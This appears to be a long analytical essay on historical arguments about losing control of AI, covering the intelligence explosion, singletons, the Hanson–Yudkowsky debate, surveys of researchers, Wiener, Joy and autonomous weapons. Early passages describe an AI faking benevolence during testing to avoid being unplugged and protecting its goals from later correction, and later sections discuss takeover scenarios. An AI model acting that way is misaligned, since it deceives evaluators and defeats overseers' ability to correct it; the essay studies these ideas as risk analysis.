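Ordinary testing might not catch the mistake in time. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short statement of the Singularity Institute's case by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, pointed out that a weak system with any of many different goals would do best to fake benevolence until it was powerful. A chess robot that understood its situation would behave perfectly in the laboratory to avoid being unplugged, so good test results would be poor evidence that its goal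 was good.

The size of the space of possible minds shows that good behaviour isn't automatic, but not that it's unlikely, because engineers don't pick designs at random. Most ways of arranging steel won't hold up a lorry, but most bridges will. Yudkowsky also used bridges to make this point, and argued that engineers succeed because they choose designs they understand. He feared that AI researchers would accumulate algorithms that happened to work, without knowing why, and believe without good reason that the result was friendly. Whether his argument is alarming therefore depends mostly on how well researchers understand what they build.

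He also saw some hope in a system's tendency to keep its goals. When people said that a clever machine would rewrite any friendly goal, he replied that he wouldn't knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder. A machine with good goals would protect them for the same reason the chess robot protects its bad ones. The first attempt is therefore extremely important, because people may not be able to correct the machine's goals later.

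### Why ability might jump

Yudkowsky had several reasons to expect a sudden rise. One was that an AI system might rewrite the program that does its thinking, whereas people learn and invent tools but have never redesigned their own brains. He also thought people overestimate the gap between a dull person and Einstein, which is tiny compared with the gap between an amoeba and a human. Even without improving itself, a machine that got steadily better might therefore spend years below human level and then pass the whole human range in a short time.

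His best-known analogy was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. As Yudkowsky tells it in the blog post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, the reaction depended on how many other atoms each splitting atom caused to split, on average. If that number is below one, the reaction dies out, though one splitting leads to about 100 in total at 0.99 and about 1,000 at 0.999. At one or above, the reaction sustains itself. Fermi calculated that the reactor would cross this threshold between layers 56 and 57, so adding a single layer would be enough to make the reaction self-sustaining.

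The analogy shows that smooth progress can have a sudden effect. But Fermi knew which number to measure and could calculate where the threshold was. Nobody had a comparable number for AI in 2008, so the analogy couldn't show that a threshold existed, let alone how close it was.

A simple equation shows what the claim about speed depends on:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here I is a system's ability, dI/dt is how fast that ability grows, k sets the starting pace, and p determines how strongly ability affects the pace of improvement. With p = 0.5, a system needs four times the ability to improve twice as fast. With p = 1, twice the ability doubles the pace, and with p = 2, it quadruples the pace. The table is an illustration, not a forecast, and starts each case at I = 1 with k = 0.1 a year.

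| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | Infinite |

All three systems start at the same pace, and after five years they are still fairly close. Someone with imperfect measurements from those five years might not be able to tell an explosion from modest growth. This weakens both confident forecasts of an explosion and reassurance based on gradual progress so far.

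Physical limits would stop the growth before any real system became infinitely able. A less obvious problem is that the equation assumes every improvement helps with the next one instantly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, shows that the curve can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time needed for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the p = 2 system can improve only once a year, its ability is about 6 after ten years and about 16,000 after fifteen. Ord's correction removes the infinity and delays the explosion, but the growth would still be very hard to control.

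The value of p also depends on how one measures ability. Ord's example is chess, where programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the standard Elo rating scale. Elo is logarithmic, so the same record looks exponential if one instead measures the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Arguing about p makes little sense until people agree on what the variable I measures.

Good had called an intelligence explosion unquestionable. By 2013, even its best-known advocate, Yudkowsky, took the more reasonable position in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the size of the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" was an open question.

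### A single power at the top

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005, printed in a philosophy journal in 2006) defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively controls the major features of its territory, such as taxation.

A superintelligent machine is only one of Bostrom's examples of a singleton. Others include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, and a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. He thought it "more likely true than not" that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. That estimate covers all of these forms, so it does not mean that a machine will probably take over the world. Much of his evidence was the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies, which has little to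 do with AI.

Bostrom thought a singleton could end arms races and stop one group from using a new technology against everyone else. The main danger was that a bad one would have no competitors. When a single state adopts a ruinous policy, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and reformers can point to better-run countries. None of these remedies would exist under a singleton. Better surveillance might also keep a bad singleton in power permanently.

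Bostrom thought a singleton was a plausible result if one group gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build things atom by atom. The leader could then use its technology to stop others from catching up. The size of the lead depends heavily on the growth curve. If two projects follow the same equation six months apart and p = 1, the leader is always about 5 per cent more able, which hardly seems enough to take over the world. If p = 2, the leader is 10 per cent more able after five years, six times as able after 9.9 years, and about thirty times as able a month later.

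A fast rise makes a single winner more likely, but only if the follower can't copy or steal the leader's discoveries. The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this point, among others, online in late 2008. A single power could also arise slowly, by treaty or conquest, without an intelligence explosion.

### Four separate claims

The argument that a single system could escape control combines four claims: superintelligence is possible, it arrives quickly, there is only one, and it is misaligned. In this argument the last three claims depend on the first, but any one of those three can be true without the other two.

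| Conclusion | Possible | Fast | Single | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines could far surpass people one day | Needed | | | |
| People would have little time to react | Needed | Needed | | |
| One system could overrule everyone else | Needed | Helps | Needed | |
| One system takes over and does what nobody wants | Needed | Helps | Needed | Needed |
| Several systems do what nobody wants, and people can't stop them | Needed | Helps | | Needed |

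Someone who gave even odds to each of "possible", "single" and "misaligned", and treated them as independent, would put the chance of a takeover by one misaligned system at one in eight. This calculation is too simple, because evidence for a fast rise is also evidence for a single winner. But it shows how a person can find every step plausible and still think the whole story unlikely.

The AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion counts against the "fast" part of this argument. The doubts about centralised superintelligence that The New York Times reported count against the "single" part, but neither objection counts against the "misaligned" part.

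The legal philosopher John Danaher divided the argument differently. In a 2012 blog post, also called *The Singularity*, he separated it into an explosion thesis, an unfriendliness thesis and an inevitability thesis. None of the three is about whether there would be one system or many, and writers at the time often took the answer to that question for granted.

### What Chalmers granted and doubted

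The most careful philosophical treatment came from David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on consciousness. His *The Singularity*, a journal article of 2010, appeared the year after the panel met. He defined AI+ as a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

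1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. Each premise also has the condition that no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle prevents it. His claim is therefore much weaker than Vinge's or Kurzweil's, and much easier to defend.

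For the first premise, Chalmers argued that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He also argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do the same faster. He granted that every route to AI had proved surprisingly hard. He thought software was the bottleneck and that nobody was close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI by about 2040, but gave it a better-than-even chance before 2100.

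The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level system. If they program or train it, they can probably improve the method and build a cleverer one. If they copy a human brain, a more accurate copy won't be any cleverer, though it might run faster.

The third premise is Good's explosion. Chalmers identified its crucial assumption as the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious threat to this thesis. If one generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, the gains never stop but total only about 21 per cent.

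Chalmers replied that small differences in ability can have large effects. His example was Turing, who wasn't so different from an average person yet helped to design the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. This reply is rather weak, because Turing also had good teachers, colleagues and a century of mathematics to draw on, and a single great invention doesn't show that each inventor can produce a better one. Few critics pursued the point, however. In a reply to 26 commentaries on the article, Chalmers expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

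He also showed that the argument doesn't depend on there being a single quantity called intelligence. It requires only that some ability, such as programming, helps to produce systems with more of the same ability, and that other abilities people care about rise with it. But a system might become a superhuman programmer without becoming much better at war or politics, and then it would be less able to take control.

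Chalmers was more cautious about the rest of the argument. He didn't try to settle whether an explosion would be good or bad. He thought machines based on human brains would probably inherit roughly human values, while other designs would need much more care. He also doubted that the first machine with the goal of causing an explosion would necessarily succeed, because existing AI+ systems with more modest goals, if there were any, might keep it under control.

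He thought the most likely obstacle was motivation, since people or machines able to build something more intelligent might decide not to. He discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, who were asking whether their government might try to prevent human-level AI because of the risks. They agreed that it wouldn't, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

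## Why did most AI researchers doubt it, and were their reasons good?

The AAAI panel's chairs never published their reasons for thinking radical outcomes unlikely. The best source for those reasons is *Smart machines* (Campbell, 2009), New Scientist's article on the July 2009 briefing. Campbell reported that the panel members admitted a runaway chain reaction of machines building better machines was theoretically possible. Most doubted it would happen in the foreseeable future, because nobody was running a project that could lead to self-improving systems. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, a panel member, added that much of AI research aimed at "idiot-savants", programs that do one narrow thing well.

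A third reason for doubt was that progress had been disappointing, as Horvitz and Selman wrote. A fourth was the feeling, which Selman later recalled, that the warnings came from outside AI and were overdone.

All four are reasons to think an intelligence explosion wouldn't happen soon. To show that it would never happen, the panel would have needed to identify an obstacle that more time and money couldn't remove, such as steeply diminishing returns to each round of improvement. The most obvious such obstacle would be that human-level AI is impossible, but the members had already agreed unanimously that it was possible in principle.

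### Testing the four reasons

The lack of projects is the best of the four reasons, because it is specific and anyone in the field could check it. Earlier experience was also discouraging. EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that could revise its own problem-solving rules, had made early gains and then stalled, as even Yudkowsky accepted. But the lack of a project is reassuring only for as long as it would take somebody to start one and succeed. No government had an atomic bomb project in 1938, and the first bomb exploded in 1945. AI in 2009 had nothing like the discovery of nuclear fission to set off a race, so the panel could reasonably feel comfortable about the next five or ten years, but this argument couldn't justify confidence much beyond that.

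Dietterich was right about narrow programs, but his remark describes what researchers had chosen to build. Their choices depended on what worked and what people would pay for, and both could change. A narrow program also isn't necessarily safe. A system that was hopeless at conversation but superb at designing AI systems would be an idiot-savant in Dietterich's sense, yet it would have the ability that Good's argument depends on.

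Slow progress is harder to assess as a reason for doubt, because the chairs measured it against "hopes and expectations over the years". AI's founders had certainly promised too much, so the field could have disappointed people even if it had not moved slowly. Some forecasts were more cautious. When the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled an audience in London in 1972, most thought human-level machines were at least 50 years away, and someone who believed them would not have been disappointed in 2009. Past slowness is still a sensible starting point for a forecast, but it leaves a very wide range of dates open, as the panel's own estimates of 20 to 1,000 years showed.

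Hanson made a better version of the complaint about outsiders than the one Selman remembered when he told Yudkowsky in 2008 that it mattered whether people with doctorates had reviewed his claims, and what they said. This is fair, since most new theories by people outside a field are wrong. But experts who dismiss a theory as hype don't review it, and the lack of review then looks like evidence against the theory. The panel was the field's best chance to break this cycle, and some of its members did ask for a proper definition of an intelligence explosion, which would have been the first step.

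The four reasons suggest that very capable machines were a long way off, but none explains how people would stay in control of them, for example through tests, off switches or laws. Horvitz told New Scientist that researchers were close to creating systems so complex and opaque that people don't understand them, which is a reason to expect less control. Dietterich's other remark, that "perhaps the singularity is not the biggest of our worries", is about priorities, and someone could agree with it and still think the long-term danger is substantial.

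So the sceptics had good reasons not to be alarmed in 2009 and to spend most of their time on other problems. Their reasons for telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely, without giving a time limit, were much weaker. A reader on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky had started, came across the interim report late and searched for anything the panel had published to justify its position, but found nothing.

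### How many researchers doubted it?

The nearest thing to a poll of ordinary AI researchers dates from 2006, when a handpicked group of academics at AI@50, a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, were asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that 41 per cent answered "more than 50 years" and 41 per cent "never", so at most 18 per cent expected it within 50 years. The wording probably pushed some people towards "never", since a machine could outperform every human engineer without simulating emotions such as jealousy or homesickness. Even so, the result fits the impression that most of the field thought the subject remote.

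In March 2009, a few weeks after the panel met at Asilomar, Goertzel and his co-authors polled 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of a human mind. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and one was a software patent attorney. The median respondent gave a machine a 10 per cent chance of passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to pass as a person) by 2020, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. These figures come from *AGI-09 Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts. The group notes that people who attend such a conference are probably much more optimistic about timing than their colleagues.

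The pollsters also asked how likely the first machine to pass the test was to turn out badly for humanity if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built it. The answers varied widely. Four people put the chance above 60 per cent for all three builders. Some respondents feared the machine itself and others the people who would control it, so these numbers can't be read as estimates of loss of control.

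The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), concluded that human-level AI in the near term deserved serious consideration. The views of 21 enthusiasts are enough to support that conclusion. The magazine article went further and said that its results broadly agreed with earlier polls, including AI@50. That is hard to reconcile with the 41 per cent of AI@50 respondents who answered "never".

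The best-known estimate of the danger comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which reports an informal questionnaire given out at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes in July 2008. The median respondent put the chance that superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity before 2100 at 5 per cent, the same as for nanotechnology weapons and slightly higher than for war. The median for extinction from all causes by then was 19 per cent.

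Respondents' median estimate of the chance that wars would kill a billion people was 30 per cent, but their median for wars causing extinction was only 4 per cent. For AI, both medians were 5 per cent. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, as one would expect if they pictured a single system beyond anyone's control.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. People who travel to a conference on catastrophes are more likely than most to expect one. The report doesn't give the number of respondents. It also leaves out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and if many did, the true median was lower than reported.

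Two other polls had similar problems. The futurist Bruce Klein got 888 answers online in 2007, but AI Impacts describes the respondents as "friends" of an unspecified kind, and Klein worked with the Singularity Institute. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a poll taken at another Oxford conference and calls it a small study of a self-selected group.

| Poll | Who answered | Main result |
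|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | Handpicked academic AI researchers | 41% "more than 50 years", 41% "never" |
| Klein, 2007 | 888 people online | Most expected AI to surpass people within about 50 years |
| Oxford, 2008 | People at a conference on catastrophes | 5% chance of extinction by AI before 2100 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 people at a conference on general AI | Even odds of passing the Turing test by 2040 |
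| Oxford, 2011 | People at a conference on machine intelligence | Even odds of human-level AI by 2050 |

A later poll illustrates how much survey results can depend on who replies. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists a response rate of 65 per cent among people at conferences on general AI, but only 10 per cent among members of the Greek AI association. The Greeks who replied gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050, only ten years later than the conference attendees. Perhaps ordinary researchers mostly agreed with the attendees, or perhaps the 90 per cent of Greek members who didn't reply thought the question was silly.

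Most AI researchers probably doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, but the evidence for this is one handpicked group, one panel and a lot of anecdotes. Nobody put the panel's question to a representative sample of researchers.

### Hanson's better objection

The most developed case against a runaway machine came from Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on their shared blog in November and December 2008, just before the panel met. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for a sudden jump in ability.

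Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, with almost unprecedented risks, and that somebody should already be working on making it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1 per cent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

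Hanson first argued from the history of growth. He counted perhaps four times when growth had become much faster, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He thought another such shift might well come within a century, and that the world economy might then double every week to month instead of roughly every 16 years. He put the chance that the pattern would break at between a quarter and a half.

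Hanson still predicted drastic change, since an economy that doubles every month is about 4,000 times as large after a year (2¹² = 4,096). But he argued that the whole economy would speed up together. When farming and industry spread, the leaders gained an advantage, but everyone else picked up their ideas, and no single farm or factory took over the world.

His second argument was about teams that build tools to build better tools. He imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps its improvements to itself until it is ready to dominate most industries, and asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to improve the work of improving computers. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s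 and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

From this he listed conditions that determine how far a winner gets ahead. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if past wins help a competitor win again. It shrinks if competitors can copy one another, share technical standards or need one another's products. The list is probably the most useful result of the debate, because people can check whether these conditions hold as the technology develops.

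### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky thought the growth record was the wrong evidence because evolution and the human brain, which had produced the growth, had themselves stayed more or less fixed. An AI that rewrote itself, he argued, would remove that limit. He compared Hanson's method to assuming that computer chips will improve at the usual rate even after the engineers start thinking a million times faster.

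This is a good reason to trust the growth record less, but we can't tell from it what to expect instead. Yudkowsky admitted he could say "things should speed up here" but not by how much. He also argued that his week-long explosion only sounds extreme because humans think slowly, since a 2008 processor could do about 10¹⁵ operations in sequence in a week. That makes a week a long time for arithmetic, but fast arithmetic doesn't help much if the AI has to wait for an experiment to finish or a factory to deliver.

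Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would work just as well if the explosion took two years instead of a week. Hanson answered that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project might keep its secret for two years, which would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

Yudkowsky pointed out that no two AI projects at the time could exchange what their systems had learned, because each system stored its knowledge in its own form. A programmer starting a new application usually found it easier to let the program learn everything again. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many styles and then settle on common standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share. Yudkowsky described AI research in 2008 accurately, but Hanson better described what happens when a technology becomes a business.

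### Architecture or content

By December Hanson thought the issue depended on how much of a mind's ability comes from its architecture, or basic design, and how much from its content, the knowledge and skills it has accumulated. If content matters most, systems improve gradually as they accumulate it, and because much of it is shared, nobody gets very far ahead. But if architecture matters most, a small team with a few brilliant ideas could get far ahead of everyone else.

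Hanson quantified the second case. If twenty deep insights each doubled a system's effectiveness and so let it find the next, together they would multiply its ability by about a million (2²⁰). He thought this was far too little, because a system able to take over the world would need roughly the capacity of everyone in it, about ten billion times one person's. That takes 33 doublings, even for a system that starts level with a single human. The target may be too high, because a system could take over without outproducing everyone combined, and Hanson himself noted that small teams had at times suddenly acquired disproportionate power. But he was right to ask where so many insights would come from. In AI research he had seen mostly "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts".

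Yudkowsky's main evidence was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains have only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains and a very similar design, yet chimpanzees don't build cities. Modest changes in design can therefore bring huge gains, at least up to the human level. For gains beyond that level, he argued that there is nothing special about human intelligence and that a designer could correct its many visible flaws. Hanson answered that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. Hanson had the better argument, because visible flaws show that better minds are possible, but not that anyone, human or machine, would find the improvements quickly.

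### Many systems instead of one

Near the end, Yudkowsky made a point that matters more for loss of control than anything about speed. He wrote that it is much easier to argue that AI systems won't race ahead of each other than that AI systems as a group won't race ahead of humans. AI systems that didn't care about people would gain by agreeing to exclude the slow, defenceless humans from the legal system.

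Hanson disagreed. He argued that the machines would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that robbing or killing humans would endanger the institutions that protected the machines from one another. He also asked why anyone should assume that machines not specially designed to be friendly would be purely selfish.

The reply has some force, but history gives reasons to doubt it. Colonial governments often kept reliable courts for settlers while taking land from the people who already lived there. A group with most of the power can exclude outsiders and still keep contracts reliable among its own members, provided everyone can tell who the outsiders are.

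If Hanson was right, the law would keep people safe by protecting their property, as it protects a retired shareholder who no longer understands the company. But they wouldn't direct the machines that did nearly all the work, and they might be unable to stop them. His objection is therefore strong against the idea that a single system would take over, but much weaker as a reason to think people would stay in control.

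### Where the debate stopped

Hanson and Yudkowsky did not persuade each other. Hanson said the discussion had taken more time than he had, and Yudkowsky felt "burned" by it too. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records a live rematch in June 2011 and another post by Hanson in 2014. In a passage in Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again*, Yudkowsky complained that the number of possible analogies is unlimited and everyone has a different one. Hanson restated his case in his book *The Age of Em*, and Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced the extract in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson still thought it was too early to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later.

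Some readers thought both men had conceded too much. In a 2013 post on the economics site Econlib, one reader agreed with Hanson that superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places if it arrived at all, but was surprised that he found it plausible. The reader argued, among other things, that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination. That is usually good advice, but it can't settle whether to prepare for something that hasn't happened yet.

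### Replies to the panel

Few people answered the panel's report directly. Arel wrote the sharper of the two replies in the 2012 reprint of Horvitz and Selman. He thought the report reflected the field's "disappointment and frustration" at the lack of a breakthrough. He believed one might well come fairly soon, most likely from ideas borrowed from the brain. His example was "deep machine learning", which processes information in layers, somewhat as the cortex does. It belongs to the family of methods that began to spread quickly in 2012.

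Arel wanted researchers to assume that human-level AI was plausible and work through what would follow, including how long people would have before they could no longer control its development and whether anyone could keep it out of the hands of adversaries. He warned that dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He was as vague about likelihood as the panel had been, but his advice needed less support, because researchers would lose little by thinking through a problem that turned out to be remote.

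Vinge had once compared humanity's prospects to those of rabbits, but his reply was friendly. He agreed with the panel that better tools for collaboration were important, and thought they were the most important way to get a good outcome. He saw no need to "cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, as people did about climate change, because he expected more and more people to join the effort, mostly for happy reasons. He also wrote that demand for more computing and automation came from almost all directions. He meant this as agreement, but it is not very reassuring about control, because with demand that broad it is hard to see who could decide to stop.

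Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, criticized the advice to reassure the public. In *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), he grouped the panel with Kurzweil and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier as experts trying to soothe people frightened by films. He expected machines much more intelligent than humans within the lifetimes of children already born. He accepted that they would serve humans, but "not necessarily all humans".

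Machines would do what their owners wanted, but everyone else might face mass unemployment, surveillance, unstable markets and dictators with unbeatable robot armies. He thought the deeper problem was that engineers can build artificial brains of any size, while people are born with roughly similar ones. If intelligence depends on how large a brain someone can afford, and wealth depends on intelligence, then poor families can never catch up. The most intelligent minds might speak languages that ordinary people couldn't learn, and the law might come to treat ordinary people as it treats children or animals.

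Hibbard gave no real argument that the machines would stay obedient, and he conceded more to the panel than he had to. But his objection holds even if the machines obey. A dictator whose robots follow every order still controls them, but the people he rules can no longer direct, correct or stop the systems that govern their lives. The panel's doubts about self-improving machines don't apply to this case, because a surveillance system or a robot army can keep its owner in power without improving itself.

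## How did people of the time describe losing control step by step?

Long before the AAAI panel met, some writers had described people losing control of machines that neither escaped nor improved themselves. They rarely treated loss of control as a subject of its own and instead wrote about factories, weapons, aircraft and stock markets, usually with a particular failure in mind.

### Wiener on slow humans

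The earliest careful account is Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener thought that people may not be able to correct even machines much less intelligent than themselves, because machines work faster. By the time anyone understands what a machine is doing, it may have finished. He disagreed with the many people who believed that a machine can do only what its makers put into it, and so can always be corrected.

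Wiener's evidence was a program that played draughts. It went back over past games and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it, and Wiener concluded that such machines escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers. This is a weak sense of escape, since the programmer could still turn the machine off, but it shows that someone can write a program and be unable to predict its moves.

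Wiener also saw that an off switch is of little use to people who don't know when to press it. He compared them to patients with ataxia, who have sound muscles but can't stand because they can't sense their body's position. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner might go bankrupt, with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles, before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

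The damage a machine does depends on its rate of output multiplied by the time people take to notice and react. A bottle factory isn't especially fast, but with an inattentive owner it can do as much harm as a faster machine with an alert owner. The factory also has the wrong goal, since its owner wanted profit, not bottles. Wiener warned that when people can't interfere in time, they need to be sure that the machine's purpose is the one they really want.

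He applied the same reasoning to nuclear war, where he thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button. They would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

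### Joy and the drift into dependence

The best-known description of gradual loss of control appeared in Wired magazine, in an essay by Bill Joy, but Joy didn't write it. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, reproduced a long passage that he had found in a book by Kurzweil. It supposes that machines come to do everything better than people, and then argues roughly as follows:

1. Machines make better decisions than people, so people let them make more and more.
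2. The decisions needed to keep society running become too complex for people to make intelligently.
3. People can no longer switch the machines off, because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide".

In this account, people lose control without deliberately handing over power and without any machine seizing it. In the passage's other scenario, people keep control, but a tiny elite runs the large systems and everyone else is superfluous. This resembles Hibbard's later worry about machines that obey their owners.

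The passage comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. The New York Times and The Washington Post published the manifesto under duress to try to end his campaign. Joy named Kaczynski immediately after the quotation and called his actions murderous and "criminally insane". One of the bombs had gravely injured Joy's friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter, and Joy had felt that he might be the next target. Joy nevertheless saw "some merit in the reasoning in this single passage" and felt compelled to confront it.

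Joy handled the Kaczynski quotation fairly, because he said who wrote it and didn't treat Kaczynski's crimes as refuting the argument. Quoting him still made Joy easy to criticize. According to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), sensationalists, or perhaps business rivals of Joy's company, had seized on the quotation, although Joy's main concern was something else.

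The argument is incomplete. Dependence becomes a loss of control only if nobody understands the system well enough to correct it while it runs. A city would soon become uninhabitable without its water pumps, but it still controls them because engineers can repair and replace them one at a time. The passage includes a prediction that people will lose this understanding, but no explanation of why they would stop learning. A plausible reason is that few employers will pay staff to practise a job that a machine already does better.

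Joy's main fear was self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a molecule-sized machine that copies itself could spread out of control after a single laboratory accident. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead.

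Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described a slower route to extinction. In a completely free market, robot-run industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. In his account, this could happen without a single winner or a hostile machine. Moravec thought governments could delay it, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output.

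When Joy raised the prospect of people merging with robots, the computer designer Danny Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis was at peace with this. But getting used to each change is also how people would drift into the dependence that Kaczynski described.

### Five mechanisms

These texts, and the debates that followed in the next decade, contain at least five ways in which delegating decisions can weaken control.

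| Mechanism | How people lose control | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The machine acts before anyone can notice and respond | Pauses, or limits set in advance |
| Opacity | Nobody understands the machine well enough to correct it | Explanations, tests and verification |
| Dependence | Stopping the machine costs too much, or nobody can do its job | Practice and spare capacity |
| Competition | Those who keep people in charge lose to those who don't | Agreements that bind all the rivals |
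| Diffuse responsibility | Many people each make a small decision, and nobody decides about the total | An authority that oversees the whole |

A remedy for one mechanism may do nothing about another. For example, a company can solve its own problem of opacity by hiring better engineers, but it can't solve a problem of competition alone.

### Weapons

Around 2008, the debate about robots that choose their own targets centred on competition. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at the University of Sheffield, planned to warn a London defence institute in February 2008 of the first steps towards an international robot arms race, according to *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity* (2008). He also thought terrorists might soon use robots instead of suicide bombers.

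Sharkey, who wasn't afraid of clever machines, complained in a newsletter article that people were about to give decisions about killing to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". He expected robot weapons to arrive piecemeal and with little warning as prices fell. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, Sharkey (2009) wrote that robots couldn't tell fighters from civilians or judge whether the military advantage of an attack outweighed the harm to civilians. TechRadar's *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots* gives his estimate that a robot able to tell friend from foe was at least 50 years away.

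Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech, Sharkey's best-known opponent, agreed with much of this. In CounterVortex's *Scientists want moratorium in "robot race"*, Sharkey suggests that governments consider a temporary international ban, and Arkin replies that Sharkey is right to be concerned. But governments seemed determined to invest in robotic weapons, so Arkin wanted to build ethical control systems into them. He thought robots might eventually fight more ethically than people, partly because a robot feels no fear or anger and doesn't need to shoot first to save itself. His proposed "ethical governor" would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them.

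The check can be no more accurate than the robot's perception. Suppose that software labels fighters and civilians correctly 99 per cent of the time, and that 100 of the 10,000 people in a town are fighters. The software would correctly label 99 of the fighters, but it would also label 99 of the 9,900 civilians as fighters. Half of its targets would be civilians, and a governor that relies on the same labels would let the robot attack them. Real software in 2008 was much worse, so Sharkey was right about the weapons that armies could build at the time, but Arkin was right that the fair comparison is with human soldiers, who also kill civilians.

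Armies would still face pressure to compete under a ban that some countries ignored, or if every robot obeyed the law. If one army's robots fire within a second, an army that waits for an officer's approval may lose its own robots first. Both sides then have a reason to let their robots fire without approval. Horvitz raised this in 2014, when he asked what new kinds of autonomy might develop "on all sides, per competitive pressures of innovation".

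Sharkey had a similar worry about civilian robots. *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* (Sharkey, 2008) put sales of service robots, such as those that clean sewers or help surgeons, at about 5.5 million, compared with a million working industrial robots. According to *British scientist warns we must protect the vulnerable from robots* (2008), he feared that the military, industry and "busy parents" would decide how to use robots, instead of international bodies. Responsibility among parents is diffuse because each decides only for one family, and nobody decides how much childcare a whole society should leave to machines.

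### Moral machines

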